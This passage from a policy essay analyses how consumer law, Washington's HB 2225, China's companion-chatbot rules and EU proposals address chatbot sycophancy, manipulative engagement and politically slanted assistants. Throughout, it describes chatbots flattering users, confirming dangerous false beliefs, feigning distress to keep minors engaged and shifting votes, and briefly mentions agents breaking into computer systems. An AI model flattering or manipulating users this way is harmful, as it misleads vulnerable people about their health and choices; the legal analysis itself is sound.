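Every claim except the ninth is against both OpenAI and Altman. The state wants a jury trial, damages, and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. It also wants permanent orders to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks, collecting young children's data without consent, and continuing the other practices the state calls unlawful.

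Some of these claims look weaker than others. Florida courts find a contract unconscionable only if a party lacked a meaningful choice and the terms are unreasonably one-sided. The state identifies take-it-or-leave-it terms, but its evidence of unfair content mostly concerns safety claims and missing safeguards, which are not contract terms. The seventh and eighth claims require ChatGPT to be a product. In separate lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI disputes that ChatGPT is a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The consumer statute also covers services, so this dispute should not affect the first four claims.

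None of the ten claims concerns elections or political opinions.

### OpenAI's response and the state of the case

OpenAI's first move was to transfer the suit to federal court on 2 July, arguing that the claim about children's data depended on the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. Florida had expressly disclaimed any federal claim and accused the company of stalling. A federal judge had returned the case to state court by mid-September, according to Dickerson's (2026) *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*. Altman has reserved the right to argue that Florida's courts lack personal jurisdiction over him.

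OpenAI has publicly denied that ChatGPT was responsible for the university shooting and says it wants to work with Florida and other states on industry-wide policies. Its legal arguments are clearer in the suits by victims and their families, where it maintains that a chatbot isn't liable when a criminal uses factual information. *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that the company asked again in November to have several of these suits dismissed. One plaintiff, a widow, has argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

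The argument about factual information would not help OpenAI much with flattery. If the complaint is right, ChatGPT gave Brooks false information, not accurate information that he then misused.

On 28 September, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction, an order that would apply until the case ends. The court had apparently not ruled by October, when the Hindustan Times described the request.

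### What counts as deception

Under the test that Florida quotes, a business acts deceptively if its representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to the consumer's detriment. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, applies a very similar test, but also requires the misleading point to be material, meaning likely to affect what consumers buy or how they use it. Neither test requires intent to deceive.

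A false claim about safety testing fits this test well. If the company in the flattery example advertised that it checks every update for sycophancy but skipped the check on this one, the claim would be false, and people who ask an assistant about their health would care about it. A regulator would not have to find a user who was harmed.

The test is harder to apply to the flattering replies. When the assistant tells a woman that she can safely stop her medicine, the statement is false and she may rely on it. But the company could argue that a reply generated in response to her words is not a claim it makes to consumers about its product. Florida mostly avoids this problem because its third claim focuses on OpenAI's marketing, its failure to warn, and ChatGPT's human manner, including its use of "I".

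The company might also deceive people by not disclosing the flattery, depending on what it left out. In the example, the assistant confirms a seriously false belief for 6 in 10,000 users after the update, up from 5. Few people would change assistants over that increase, but they might well care that the assistant tends to agree with them whatever the facts are. The stronger claim is therefore that the company failed to disclose this general tendency, which existed before the update. A warning on the product might be enough to answer that claim.

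### The 1980 statement on unfairness

The test of unfairness requires no false statement, so it suits flattery better. In December 1980, the FTC explained in a letter to two senators how it would use its power over unfair practices. Congress had recently curbed the agency after it proposed restricting television advertising to young children, so the letter was partly a promise of restraint. It set out three conditions, which Congress wrote into the FTC's governing statute in 1994:

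- *Substantial injury.* The practice causes substantial injury to consumers or is likely to.
- *No reasonable way to avoid it.* Consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves.
- *No greater benefit.* Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury.

The most important part of the statement for mass persuasion is a footnote, which accepts that an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to a large number of people or creates a significant risk of concrete harm. A company that takes one dollar from each of ten million customers has caused a substantial injury, even if no customer would bother to complain. The footnote largely removes what Smuha calls the threshold problem.

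The kind of harm matters as well as the amount. The harms that count are usually financial losses and unjustified risks to health and safety. Emotional effects and other subjective harms do not ordinarily make a practice unfair, and the FTC promised not to ban an advertisement merely because it offended some viewers' tastes or social beliefs. It made an exception for extreme cases that cause clear, tangible injury, such as harassing late-night telephone calls.

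Florida courts give great weight to the FTC's interpretations, but the state also has an older test. In a 2003 decision, Florida's Supreme Court described a practice as unfair if it offends established public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". Because of the word "or", a practice could be unfair under this test even if it injured nobody. Florida quotes both tests and says OpenAI's practices are unfair under both. The FTC dropped a similar criterion in 1980 as largely duplicative, because truly unethical conduct almost always injures consumers or violates public policy.

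### The flattery example

The update in the flattery example led the assistant to confirm a seriously false belief for 10,000 more people. Holding a false belief is probably too subjective to count as an injury. But if one in 20 of these people stopped taking a necessary medicine and became ill, the update would have injured 500 people, and a court would very likely consider that substantial. Because these are serious injuries to a few users rather than small ones to many, the case depends on the statement's language about health and concrete risk.

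Small financial losses offer another route. If flattery persuades 1 user in 100 to keep a $20 monthly subscription they would otherwise have cancelled, the total is $20 million a month. By Florida's account, Brooks's upgrade would be one such payment. The company would reply that these users received the service they paid for and liked it, which would be hard to refute for most of them.

Florida alleges that ChatGPT fosters loneliness and dependence. These harms are more difficult to address under the 1980 statement, and a regulator would do better to prove their consequences, such as medical treatment or lost jobs.

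Users might avoid the injury by asking a doctor, and the company could display a warning telling them to. But people can only guard against flattery if they notice it, and participants in Cheng's experiments often called the flattering chatbot objective. The 1980 statement also covers sellers' undue influence over highly susceptible people, and its example is fake cures sold to seriously ill cancer patients. Someone in the early stages of a delusion is similarly susceptible, although the company may not know it has such a user.

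Whether a practice's benefits outweigh its harms depends on how one defines the practice. The benefits of offering a chatbot to 100 million people could easily outweigh 500 illnesses, but the only benefit of an update that made the chatbot more flattering is that some users enjoyed the praise. Florida's argument against particular features that promote compulsive use is much easier to win than the broader argument in its defective design claim, that the dangers outweigh any benefit of having a chatbot available.

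The number of users affects these conditions differently. The update would almost certainly injure nobody if it reached 100 users, but it would plainly cause injury if it reached 100 million. A larger audience can therefore bring a practice within the law's reach. But the benefits grow at the same rate as the harm, so a larger audience cannot make a practice unfair if its benefits already outweigh its harm per user on average.

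### The ballot example

Voters in the ballot example lost no money and suffered no harm to their health. A lawyer could try to find a financial loss in the measure's defeat. If the measure would have cut electricity bills by $30 a year for 4 million households, its defeat would cost them $120 million a year together, which sounds like a small harm to many people. But the loss comes from a lawful vote, and some of those households voted against the measure. To weigh the benefits, a court would also have to decide whether the measure was a good idea.

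Often there is no commercial claim either, because the assistant makes true statements about a public question without offering anything for sale. Florida defines trade broadly enough to cover providing a chatbot, and argues that people who use the free version give their data in exchange. That makes OpenAI's treatment of its users a matter of trade, but a chatbot's statement about a ballot measure is still not a sales pitch. A campaign with its own chatbot would be even further from ordinary commerce.

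The company would face more legal risk if it had advertised the assistant as politically neutral. That would be a false claim about the product, and many people would choose another assistant if they knew about the slant. A regulator could bring a deception case without showing that anybody's vote changed. The remedy would be modest, however, because the company could stop calling the assistant neutral, or disclose the slant, without changing the assistant's answers.

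Florida's older test of unfairness might go further. Fair elections are an established public policy, and a judge could consider it unethical to slant an assistant secretly. But this would be a bold use of a consumer statute and would invite a free speech defence. The test also would not easily cover a slant that arose in training without anyone's knowledge.

Public nuisance, the tenth claim, is in some ways closer to the harm at issue. It protects rights that the public holds in common, so the state need not add up losses to individual customers. It can also lead to large awards. According to Tom's Hardware, New Mexico won a $567 million order against Meta on this ground in August 2026. But Florida's case concerns health and safety, and a definition of nuisance that covered true but one-sided answers about a ballot measure would also cover many newspapers.

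### Does consumer law work only case by case?

A single consumer protection case can cover many victims. Florida is suing OpenAI on behalf of everybody in the state, and it can rely on evidence about users as a group. People who want a dedicated AI law often object that consumer law deals with one case at a time, which is true in the sense that somebody has to choose a defendant and prove a violation.

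This largely solves the problem of proof in the flattery example, because a regulator doesn't need to know which of the 60,000 cases the update caused. It can show the increase with the company's own comparison of the old and new versions, if the company made one and the regulator can obtain it. A court would still face the problem when dividing compensation among the victims, but not when imposing penalties, which go to the state.

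Penalties can grow with the number of users, depending on what a court counts as a violation. In New Mexico's case against Meta, the jury found 75,000 violations. At that state's maximum of $5,000 each, this produced a penalty of $375 million. Florida's maximum is twice as high. Suppose that 5 million of the 100 million users in the flattery example live in Florida, and that the company should have known what its update would do:

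| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The update | 1 | $10,000 |
| Each extra Floridian confirmed in a false belief | 500 | $5 million |
| Each Floridian so confirmed, whether or not because of the update | 3,000 | $30 million |
| Each Floridian who received the update | 5 million | $50 billion |

SB 53 raises a similar question about what counts as a single incident, but the answer there determines whether the law applies at all, whereas in Florida's case it affects only the size of the penalty. No court is likely to impose $50 billion for one update, but even the threat of a much smaller sum could push a company to settle. The range of possible penalties makes it hard for a company to know in advance how much care the law requires.

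Consumer law also has some general rules, and Florida's fourth claim borrows one of them, the federal rule on children's privacy. It requires parental consent before an online service collects a young child's data, and a regulator does not have to prove each time that a violation is harmful. The FTC can write rules against other unfair or deceptive practices that are widespread, but for most of them it must follow a procedure that takes years. It has no such rule on sycophancy. Florida therefore has to establish from general principles that flattering users is unlawful, and another state suing another company might have to do so again.

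### Letters, inquiries and a settlement

In December 2025, 42 attorneys general sent a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, warning that "sycophantic and delusional" outputs might already violate state law. They asked the companies to test their models for such outputs before release, to let independent auditors examine the models and publish the results, and to notify users who had received harmful outputs, much as companies notify customers after a data breach.

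These requests come closer to covering the flattery example than anything in SB 53. Notifying users would be especially useful, since users who trust the chatbot have no reason to suspect that anything went wrong. It would also be difficult, because the company would have to search private conversations with an error-prone classifier and then tell people, some of them delusional, that their chatbot had misled them.

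However, a company that ignores a letter breaks the law only if its conduct was already unlawful. The letter's main legal effect may come in a later case, where the company will struggle to argue that it could not have known about the danger. Attorneys general can also demand documents. In June 2026, a coalition of 42 of them subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Tom's Hardware, which reported in late August that none had yet filed a complaint. A subpoena could produce the comparison data that Florida's complaint lacks.

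The FTC began its own inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Character Technologies and xAI, to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers, how they make money from engagement, and what they tell users and parents. The agency can use this power to study an industry without suspecting any company of breaking the law. It can see internal figures that outside researchers cannot, though the public may see only a summary. Because the inquiry focuses on companionship and young people, it leaves out most of the flattery example and all of the ballot example.

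The FTC's settlement with Amazon, also from September 2025, shows how much the agency can achieve when many people suffer the same small loss. The FTC had accused Amazon of using confusing screens to enrol people in its Prime subscription without proper consent, and of making it difficult to cancel. Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing, including $1.5 billion in refunds to about 35 million customers, or roughly $43 each. The settlement also required a clear button for declining Prime and an easier way to cancel.

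The FTC's case against Amazon had advantages that a case about flattery would lack. Amazon's records showed who had paid and how much. Investigators could see that a button was missing from a screen, and every customer who reached that screen saw much the same thing. The FTC could also seek a civil penalty under a specific federal statute on online subscriptions. It generally cannot obtain one for a first violation of the broad ban on unfair and deceptive practices. Florida can, so a state may be a greater legal threat to an AI company than the FTC.

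### What a court order can change

A court order can affect many people, because all of a chatbot's users depend on the same few models. Florida's court can regulate only what OpenAI does in the state. But if it ordered the company to reduce sycophancy, OpenAI would probably find it simpler to retrain its model for everyone than to maintain a separate one for Floridians. Other changes are easier to limit to Florida. For example, OpenAI could use a different system prompt there to stop ChatGPT from saying "I".

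*Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida's request for a temporary injunction asks for a ban on such first-person language and for an order to stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged. Florida also wants OpenAI to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT and to stop misrepresenting its safety and accuracy. These changes would not necessarily reduce flattery. Cheng and colleagues found that a flattering reply changed people's judgement just as much when they thought it came from a machine, so removing "I" may do little to weaken that effect. An order about prolonging conversations addresses the problem more directly, but it needs a workable definition, because a chatbot that offers to explain a medicine's side effect also prolongs the conversation in a useful way.

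Florida's boldest request is an order barring OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. This would give a consumer court some control over a model before release, which SB 53 gives no regulator. Stan quotes the state's argument that OpenAI's leaders have publicly endorsed such restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But much of the request's evidence concerns agents that broke into computer systems, and it would support limits on hacking better than limits on persuasion. The judge would also have to decide before trial what counts as a guardrail and who is independent enough to approve one.

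Stopping new models could even prolong the harm from flattery. OpenAI claims that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o. If that is true, a court order halting development in the spring of 2025 would have left people using GPT-4o.

A better order would require OpenAI to test each update without restricting development. The FTC's 2019 settlement with Facebook imposed a similar duty, requiring the company to review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before introducing it. A settlement with OpenAI could require a sycophancy test before every release, a limit on how much the sycophancy rate may rise, and an outside auditor. A court could then enforce what is now a promise OpenAI can withdraw.

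Enforcement under consumer protection law would still come after the harm. A company that has never faced a consumer case has no general duty under this law to test its chatbot for flattery, report the results or wait for approval. It may test because it fears a lawsuit, but a lawsuit depends on somebody noticing the harm, and flattered users tend not to complain. An order also binds only the defendant. If a settlement required OpenAI to test every update, a competitor with just as many users could still release a flattering one without testing it.

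## Rules against design that fosters dependence: Washington State and China

A regulator who sues under general consumer law has to argue that a practice was unfair, usually by pointing to people it has injured. Legislators can avoid that argument by banning a specific practice in advance. In 2026, Washington State and China both did this for chatbot design that encourages people to depend on the chatbot.

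Such a rule has no severity threshold. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot that she is going to bed, and it replies that it will be hurt and lonely if she leaves. SB 53 could cover that reply only as part of a catastrophe. Washington's act requires the operator to take reasonable measures to prevent such replies, whether she is the only user or one of 100 million.

| | Washington's HB 2225 | China's rules on human-like interaction |
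|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2027 | 15 July 2026 |
| Systems | Chatbots able to sustain a relationship across several conversations | Public services that offer continuing emotional interaction in a human-like style |
| People protected from manipulative techniques | Minors | All users |
| Enforcers | The state attorney general and private plaintiffs | The Cyberspace Administration and other authorities |
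| Penalties | Those of the state's Consumer Protection Act | Suspension or closure of the service, and fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |
| Duties that depend on the number of users | None stated | A safety assessment at 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly users |

### Washington's eight techniques

Governor Bob Ferguson requested the Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) and signed it in March. Its main rule on dependence applies when an operator knows that a user is under 18, or directs its chatbot at minors. The operator must then take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that start or prolong an emotional relationship. The act lists eight:

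- prompting the user to come back for emotional support or companionship
- excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use
- imitating a romantic partner
- feigning distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete her account
- outputs designed to isolate her from family and friends, or to make her rely on the chatbot alone for support
- encouraging her to keep things from her parents or other trusted adults
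- statements designed to discourage breaks, or to suggest that she needs to return often
- asking for gifts or purchases as if the relationship depended on them

The word "including" introduces the list, so a court could add to it. Pincus, in *HB 2225 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony, followup email, and thoughts on amendments*, told legislators that they had left out the most powerful technique, a chatbot's use of "I" to refer to itself, but they did not add it.

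The Washington State Legislature's original bill required operators to prohibit these techniques. The final wording, "reasonable measures", is fairer to a company whose model produces millions of different replies, because one bad reply is not automatically a violation. But it also makes compliance harder to check. An investigator can open an account as a 15-year-old, say goodbye and see what the chatbot replies, but she needs the company's records to find out how hard it tried to prevent that reply.

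Adults get less protection. The operator must tell them at the start of an interaction, and every three hours afterward, that the chatbot is not human. It must also have a procedure for users who mention suicide or self-harm, and publish how many crisis referrals it made in the previous year. Even so, Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) rates Washington's act as more prescriptive than the companion chatbot laws of California and Oregon.

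Any violation of HB 2225 counts as an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's Consumer Protection Act, so the attorney general doesn't have to persuade a judge that a chatbot's guilt-tripping is unfair, as Florida has to do for flattery. A private plaintiff must also show an injury to "business or property". Money a teenager paid to keep her virtual boyfriend counts, but losing time with her friends does not. Lawyers disagree about whether a successful plaintiff can also claim statutory damages, which are fixed sums set by law. The Future of Privacy Forum lists Washington among the states that have them, while LexBlog reports that there are none, and HB 2225 names no amount.

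### China's rules on emotional interaction

Five Chinese authorities, led by the Cyberspace Administration, issued their rules in April 2026. *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, gives the full text, which contains two kinds of rule against dependence.

Article 8 prohibits providers from catering to users so excessively that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. It also prohibits using psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that damage their lawful interests. Both bans require harm as well as a prohibited technique, though harm to one person seems to be enough. Article 10 prohibits providers from making it a goal to replace people's social lives, control their minds or induce addiction. A breach requires no harm, but a regulator would have to show that the company had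 one of these goals.

The service must also remind people of the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without trying to keep them talking. If a user's life seems to be in danger, or the user is suffering a serious financial loss, the provider must step in and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Minors may not have virtual partners or relatives, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other human-like service.

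The fines are tiny for a company like ByteDance. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they usually range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and the maximum of 200,000 applies only when a violation has endangered life or health and caused harm. An order to stop the service is a far greater threat. App stores must check that a service has completed its safety assessment before they list it.

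### What ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew

Large Chinese companies reacted before the rules took effect. Chen (2026), in *Are we human?*, reported in early July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable the customised human-like agents in their chatbots, Doubao and Qwen. ByteDance planned to take the personas on Doubao, China's most popular chatbot with more than 300 million monthly users, offline on 15 July, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. Alibaba planned to disable Qwen's human-like agents on 10 July and some other agent features on 15 July. Tencent had done the same with its chatbot Yuanbao's human-like agents in June.

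Users had built these personas with a few lines of text. The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that the favourites included virtual boyfriends and girlfriends, unlicensed therapists and imitations of pop stars. But ByteDance stayed in the business, and its notice directed Doubao's users to a separate companion app.

The companies have not explained the split in detail, but a possible motive is the rules' exemption for question-answering services, work assistants and educational tools that involve no continuing emotional interaction. By moving the personas elsewhere, ByteDance can argue that Doubao is now an ordinary assistant, and it avoids having to collect emergency contacts from 300 million people. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, had warned that an earlier draft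 could impose significant compliance burdens.

This reduces the number of people who come across a virtual girlfriend while looking for help with everyday tasks, but it doesn't change how the assistant itself talks to users. Someone can still confide in Doubao every night, and Doubao can still agree with him too readily.

### Assistants, adults and accidental flattery

Washington's definition is better suited to such an assistant, because it depends on what a chatbot can do, not on how the company markets it. A general-purpose assistant that remembers its users and answers warmly can probably "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The only virtual assistants the act's text excludes are stand-alone voice devices, such as smart speakers, that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to stir emotions, although Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*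 lists general virtual assistants among the exclusions. The act also excludes bots used *only* for purposes such as productivity or customer service, but few people use ChatGPT only for those.

Washington's protections depend more on the user's age than on the type of chatbot. An adult in the early stages of a delusion gets a reminder every three hours that she is talking to a machine. Judging by Cheng's experiments, this probably does little against flattery. China protects adults too, but gives extra protection only to the young and the old. In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in a Chinese university journal, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise this as too crude and propose taking users' mental state into account.

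Neither rule deals well with a model that becomes flattering by accident, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. Washington's list covers excessive praise only if it is "designed" to foster attachment or prolong use. OpenAI could argue that the praise was an unintended result of training on users' ratings. That defence would be weaker if the company knew about the praise and kept it because people stayed longer. The fourth technique, feigned distress, has no design condition, so an operator must guard against it even if the model learned it from romantic novels in its training data.

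In China, Article 10's rule on dependence covers only companies that aim at it, and Article 8 applies only once flattery has damaged someone's relationships or interests. A less prominent rule may be more useful. It requires providers to set safety requirements for each stage of a service's life, including upgrades, and to find and correct systematic errors promptly. An update that makes a companion more sycophantic seems to count as such an error, whether or not anyone intended it.

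### Do the duties grow with the number of users?

No duty in Washington's act begins or increases at a given number of users. A court might expect more thorough measures from a company with 100 million users than from a student with 100, but only because the act uses the word "reasonable".

Some of China's requirements depend on how many people use a service. A provider must submit a safety assessment when it launches a service, when new technology changes the service significantly, and when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment must cover the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service, and provincial officials review the reports every year. Providers must also have staff and technical controls that match the service's scale.

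At the flattery example's rate of 1 extra case in 10,000, a service with 100,000 monthly users would have ten extra cases. A service therefore reaches China's threshold well before it has enough users for an update to injure 51 people at that rate. China sets no higher threshold, and the maximum fine is the same for a service with 100 million users as for one with 100,000.

### The two examples

In the flattery example, suppose that 2 million of the assistant's 100 million users live in Washington and that the company knows that 100,000 of them are minors. The update confirms a seriously false belief for about 200 more people in the state, about 10 of them known minors. Washington's list could help at most those 10, and probably not all of them, because agreeing that someone can stop her medicine is not the same as praising her and does not necessarily prolong an emotional relationship.

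China's rules would also protect adults if the assistant counts as an emotional service. The exemption for question-answering services probably applies when a user asks one question about her medicine, but probably not when she has discussed her illness with the same sympathetic persona for months. Even then, to find a violation, a regulator would have to classify the assistant's agreement with her as psychological manipulation, or show that excessive catering had made her dependent and harmed her relationships.

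Neither rule covers the ballot example. Washington's list protects minors, and voters are adults. China exempts assistants that only answer questions, and true answers about a public measure are hardly psychological manipulation. The Chinese rules also push political answers in one direction. The article that forbids excessive catering bans content contrary to "socialist core values", and training data must conform to those values too. These rules would do little to restrict an assistant that gave only the government's side.

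### Proving that a design caused harm

Technique rules also spare the regulator from having to argue causation, which a trial in Los Angeles showed to be difficult. Kaley, now 20, started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and blamed them for her anxiety and depression. On 25 March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google negligent and awarded her $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, with Meta to pay 70%. According to KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), it was the first time a jury had treated social media apps as defective products because of addictive design.

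Kaley's lawyers pointed to endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Google's figures showed that she had watched YouTube's short videos for an average of one minute a day. But as Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains, she had to prove only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her harm, not that the apps were the only or main cause.

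So a plaintiff can win even if her distress has several causes, which is encouraging for people who blame a chatbot. But trials are a slow way to establish the point. This one took seven weeks, plus more than eight days of jury deliberation, to decide one person's case while over 1,500 similar cases waited, according to *Meta and YouTube found liable in social media addiction trial* (Duffy, 2026). The verdict about Kaley also isn't evidence that endless feeds make people depressed in general. Both companies promised to appeal, and in June a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). The New Mexico verdict against Meta, a day before Kaley's, is less relevant because it concerned the company's failure to protect children from sexual predators.

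The substantial-factor test would not help a user in the flattery example who blamed the update, because there is still only a one-in-six chance that the update made any difference to her. She would have a stronger claim if she blamed the assistant's general tendency to agree, which played a part in all 60,000 cases.

She would also have to deal with the distinction between design and content. The Los Angeles jurors had to ignore the posts and videos that Kaley saw, because a federal law known as Section 230 shields companies from liability for what others post on their sites. Jurors can judge an endless feed without looking at the posts in it, but flattery consists of the words themselves. This may help the plaintiff, because a chatbot's words come from the company's own model and Section 230 may not cover them. The company could still raise a free speech defence.

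Washington's attorney general could prove a violation of HB 2225 without any of this, but someone in Kaley's position who wanted compensation would still have to show that the technique had injured her.

### The EU's Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission proposed a similar rule in the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. The Act would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* notes that EU consumer law would address engagement-maximising features directly for the first time. The Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to the proposal, so the details may change.

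According to National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act*, the proposal covers services whose design is meant to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or can reasonably be expected to. Users could turn off autoplay, unrelated notifications, rewards for daily use and "features that simulate personal relationships". For example, the client with the injured knee could turn off his gym app's count of consecutive training days. A breach would count as unfair even without proof that it distorted anyone's decision, and fines could reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

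Because this proposal refers to what can reasonably be expected, it handles features that nobody planned better than Washington's list does. A company whose own tests show that a warmer model keeps people talking longer can hardly call that effect unforeseeable. The proposal also protects adults. A separate proposal from September, the EU KIDS Act, would govern addictive design for minors who use AI companions and general chatbots.

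Some members of the European Parliament want such features off by default. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes Kathleen Van Brempt's complaint that a hidden off switch places "all the responsibility on the user". Her point is stronger for flattery than for autoplay. People notice when another video starts, and many find it annoying, but a user who thinks her assistant is objective has no reason to look for a switch. It also isn't clear that a company could switch off a model's agreeable manner as a separate feature.

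### Companionship that people value

Many people like their AI companions, and some have few other sources of comfort. IAPP's *A View from DC* observes that chatbot laws "seek to regulate loneliness" and to decide what a healthy relationship with a machine looks like. Legislators have no special knowledge of what makes such a relationship healthy. HB 2225 acknowledges that companions can offer accessible emotional support, and China's rules encourage their use in caring for the elderly. The evidence that heavy use makes people lonelier is only correlational, so a government that takes away a companion may remove a source of comfort without making anyone less lonely.

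Supporters can reply that banning most of the techniques on Washington's list would not take away the comfort users get from a companion. A companion can listen, remember and be kind without begging the user to stay, turning her against her friends or demanding a gift. A user who values the relationship loses little if her companion doesn't pressure her to stay when she wants to log off. These techniques also work by making it harder for her to act on her own decision to leave, so the fact that she likes the product is a weak defence of them.

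The reply is weaker where a rule forbids a kind of relationship. Washington requires operators to guard against romantic role-play with a 17-year-old, and China bans virtual partners and relatives for all minors. Both can defend these rules by pointing to the users' age. China's rules do not ban virtual partners for adults, but adults still lost the personas they had made in Doubao and Qwen. Vague terms such as "excessively" probably contributed, because a company that can't tell how much warmth is allowed may choose to offer none. Banning a shorter list of specific techniques, for adults as well as minors, would protect more people than Washington's act does and give companies less reason to withdraw the whole service.

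## Proposals for regulating harm that builds up across many users

Washington's and China's rules don't cover an assistant that gives millions of voters true but one-sided answers, and American consumer law addresses an update that makes an assistant flatter users only after it has hurt people. Four proposals try to fill these gaps. The first would leave frontier AI laws unchanged and rely on other statutes, and the second would extend frontier laws to cover manipulation. The third borrows from environmental law, and the fourth from the inspection of food and other products. In the United States, the First Amendment would limit all four because it protects a great deal of persuasion.

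### Keeping frontier laws to catastrophe

Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, worries that the category of frontier models is already becoming too large. Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025. She cites the research institute Epoch AI, which projects that about 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. Developers can also copy much of a large model's ability into a smaller one that stays below the threshold. Maldonado wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, define the category by dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

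She would leave discrimination, surveillance and data misuse to laws on how people use AI systems, such as Colorado's statute on automated decisions. Otherwise, she argues, the frontier category would become a catch-all. She doesn't say where manipulation belongs. She notes that the EU code counts it as a systemic risk, but the American definitions of catastrophic risk don't include it. Under her scheme, a state would therefore presumably need a separate law on manipulation.

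Maldonado also thinks the two kinds of law should refer to each other where appropriate. For example, an election law could let officials request a developer's safety tests when they investigate a slanted assistant. At present they would find nothing useful, because SB 53 requires tests only for catastrophic risks. A cross-reference gives a regulator only the information that a law already requires the company to collect.

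The main objection to Maldonado's approach of regulating use is that flattery can come from how a company builds a model. An employer who rejects applicants with a hiring tool has chosen how to use it. But when ChatGPT flattered its users in April 2025, they had only asked it questions, and the fault lay in its training. A supporter of Maldonado's approach can reply that OpenAI also operates ChatGPT, so a law on use can hold it responsible as the operator, as Washington's act does for companion chatbots. A law on use can also cover persuasive models that are too small to meet any compute threshold.

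That is a good reply for flattery, but for the ballot example it depends on a state passing an election law that the courts will uphold, and judges have already struck down several narrower election laws.

### A trigger based on reach and measured effect

The case for widening frontier laws is that some harms are invisible in any single conversation. In *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues give the example of a government agency that invites public comments. A million comments written with AI could overwhelm the agency, even if each one is harmless on its own and complies with the AI company's policies. They recommend basing safety thresholds on what a system can do.

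In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards offer four criteria for deciding when a risk is systemic: the scale of the damage, collective harm beyond the sum of individual harms, irreversibility, and connections that let a failure spread. They criticise the EU AI Act for tying systemic risk to the most advanced models, because a less advanced system can do widespread damage if enough institutions rely on it.

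A legislature could turn these ideas into a trigger that requires no deaths or lost dollars. One possible version is:

- *Reach.* If at least 1 million people in the country use a chatbot each month, its operator must test how it influences them, however little computing power went into the model.
- *Measured effect.* The tests compare the chatbot with a balanced answer or with its own previous version. They count how many voters change sides, minus those who switch the other way, and how many more people end up with a false belief that endangers their health, safety or savings.
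- *Scale.* The operator multiplies the effect per user by the number of users who raise the subject. If the result is at least 10,000 votes in an election margin, or 1,000 more people with a dangerous false belief, it must publish the results and either reduce the effect or justify it to a regulator.
- *Open advocacy.* Answers do not count if the user asked for one side's case, or if the product plainly tells users which side it is on.

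The number of people a model reaches has to be enough on its own to trigger the duty to test. If the duty began only after someone had measured a large effect, a company could avoid it by never measuring.

Both examples would exceed the limits. The slanted assistant moves the margin by 400,000 votes, 40 times the limit of 10,000, and the flattering update affects 10,000 more people, 10 times the limit of 1,000. Both limits are arbitrary, but changing them would not fix the trigger's other faults.

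Its worst fault is that the limit on votes is too low to measure. If 10 million voters consult an assistant, it reaches the limit by making one in 2,000 of them change sides, which shifts the margin by 10,000 votes. To have an 80% chance of detecting that effect by comparing two randomly chosen groups of voters, a company would need about 16 million people in each group, which is more users than the assistant has. Asking participants beforehand how they plan to vote would reduce the number needed, but probably not enough to make the test practical.

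Legislators could regulate only assistants that change the votes of at least one voter in 100, an effect researchers can realistically measure. But the law would then exempt an assistant that switched one in 200 of its 50 million voting users from one candidate to the other, which would move the margin by half a million votes.

The trigger could also flag an assistant for being accurate. Suppose many voters wrongly believe that a measure would close the local hospital. An assistant that corrects them will move votes towards the measure. If the "balanced" answer in the test repeats the hospital claim as one side's argument, the accurate assistant will look slanted.

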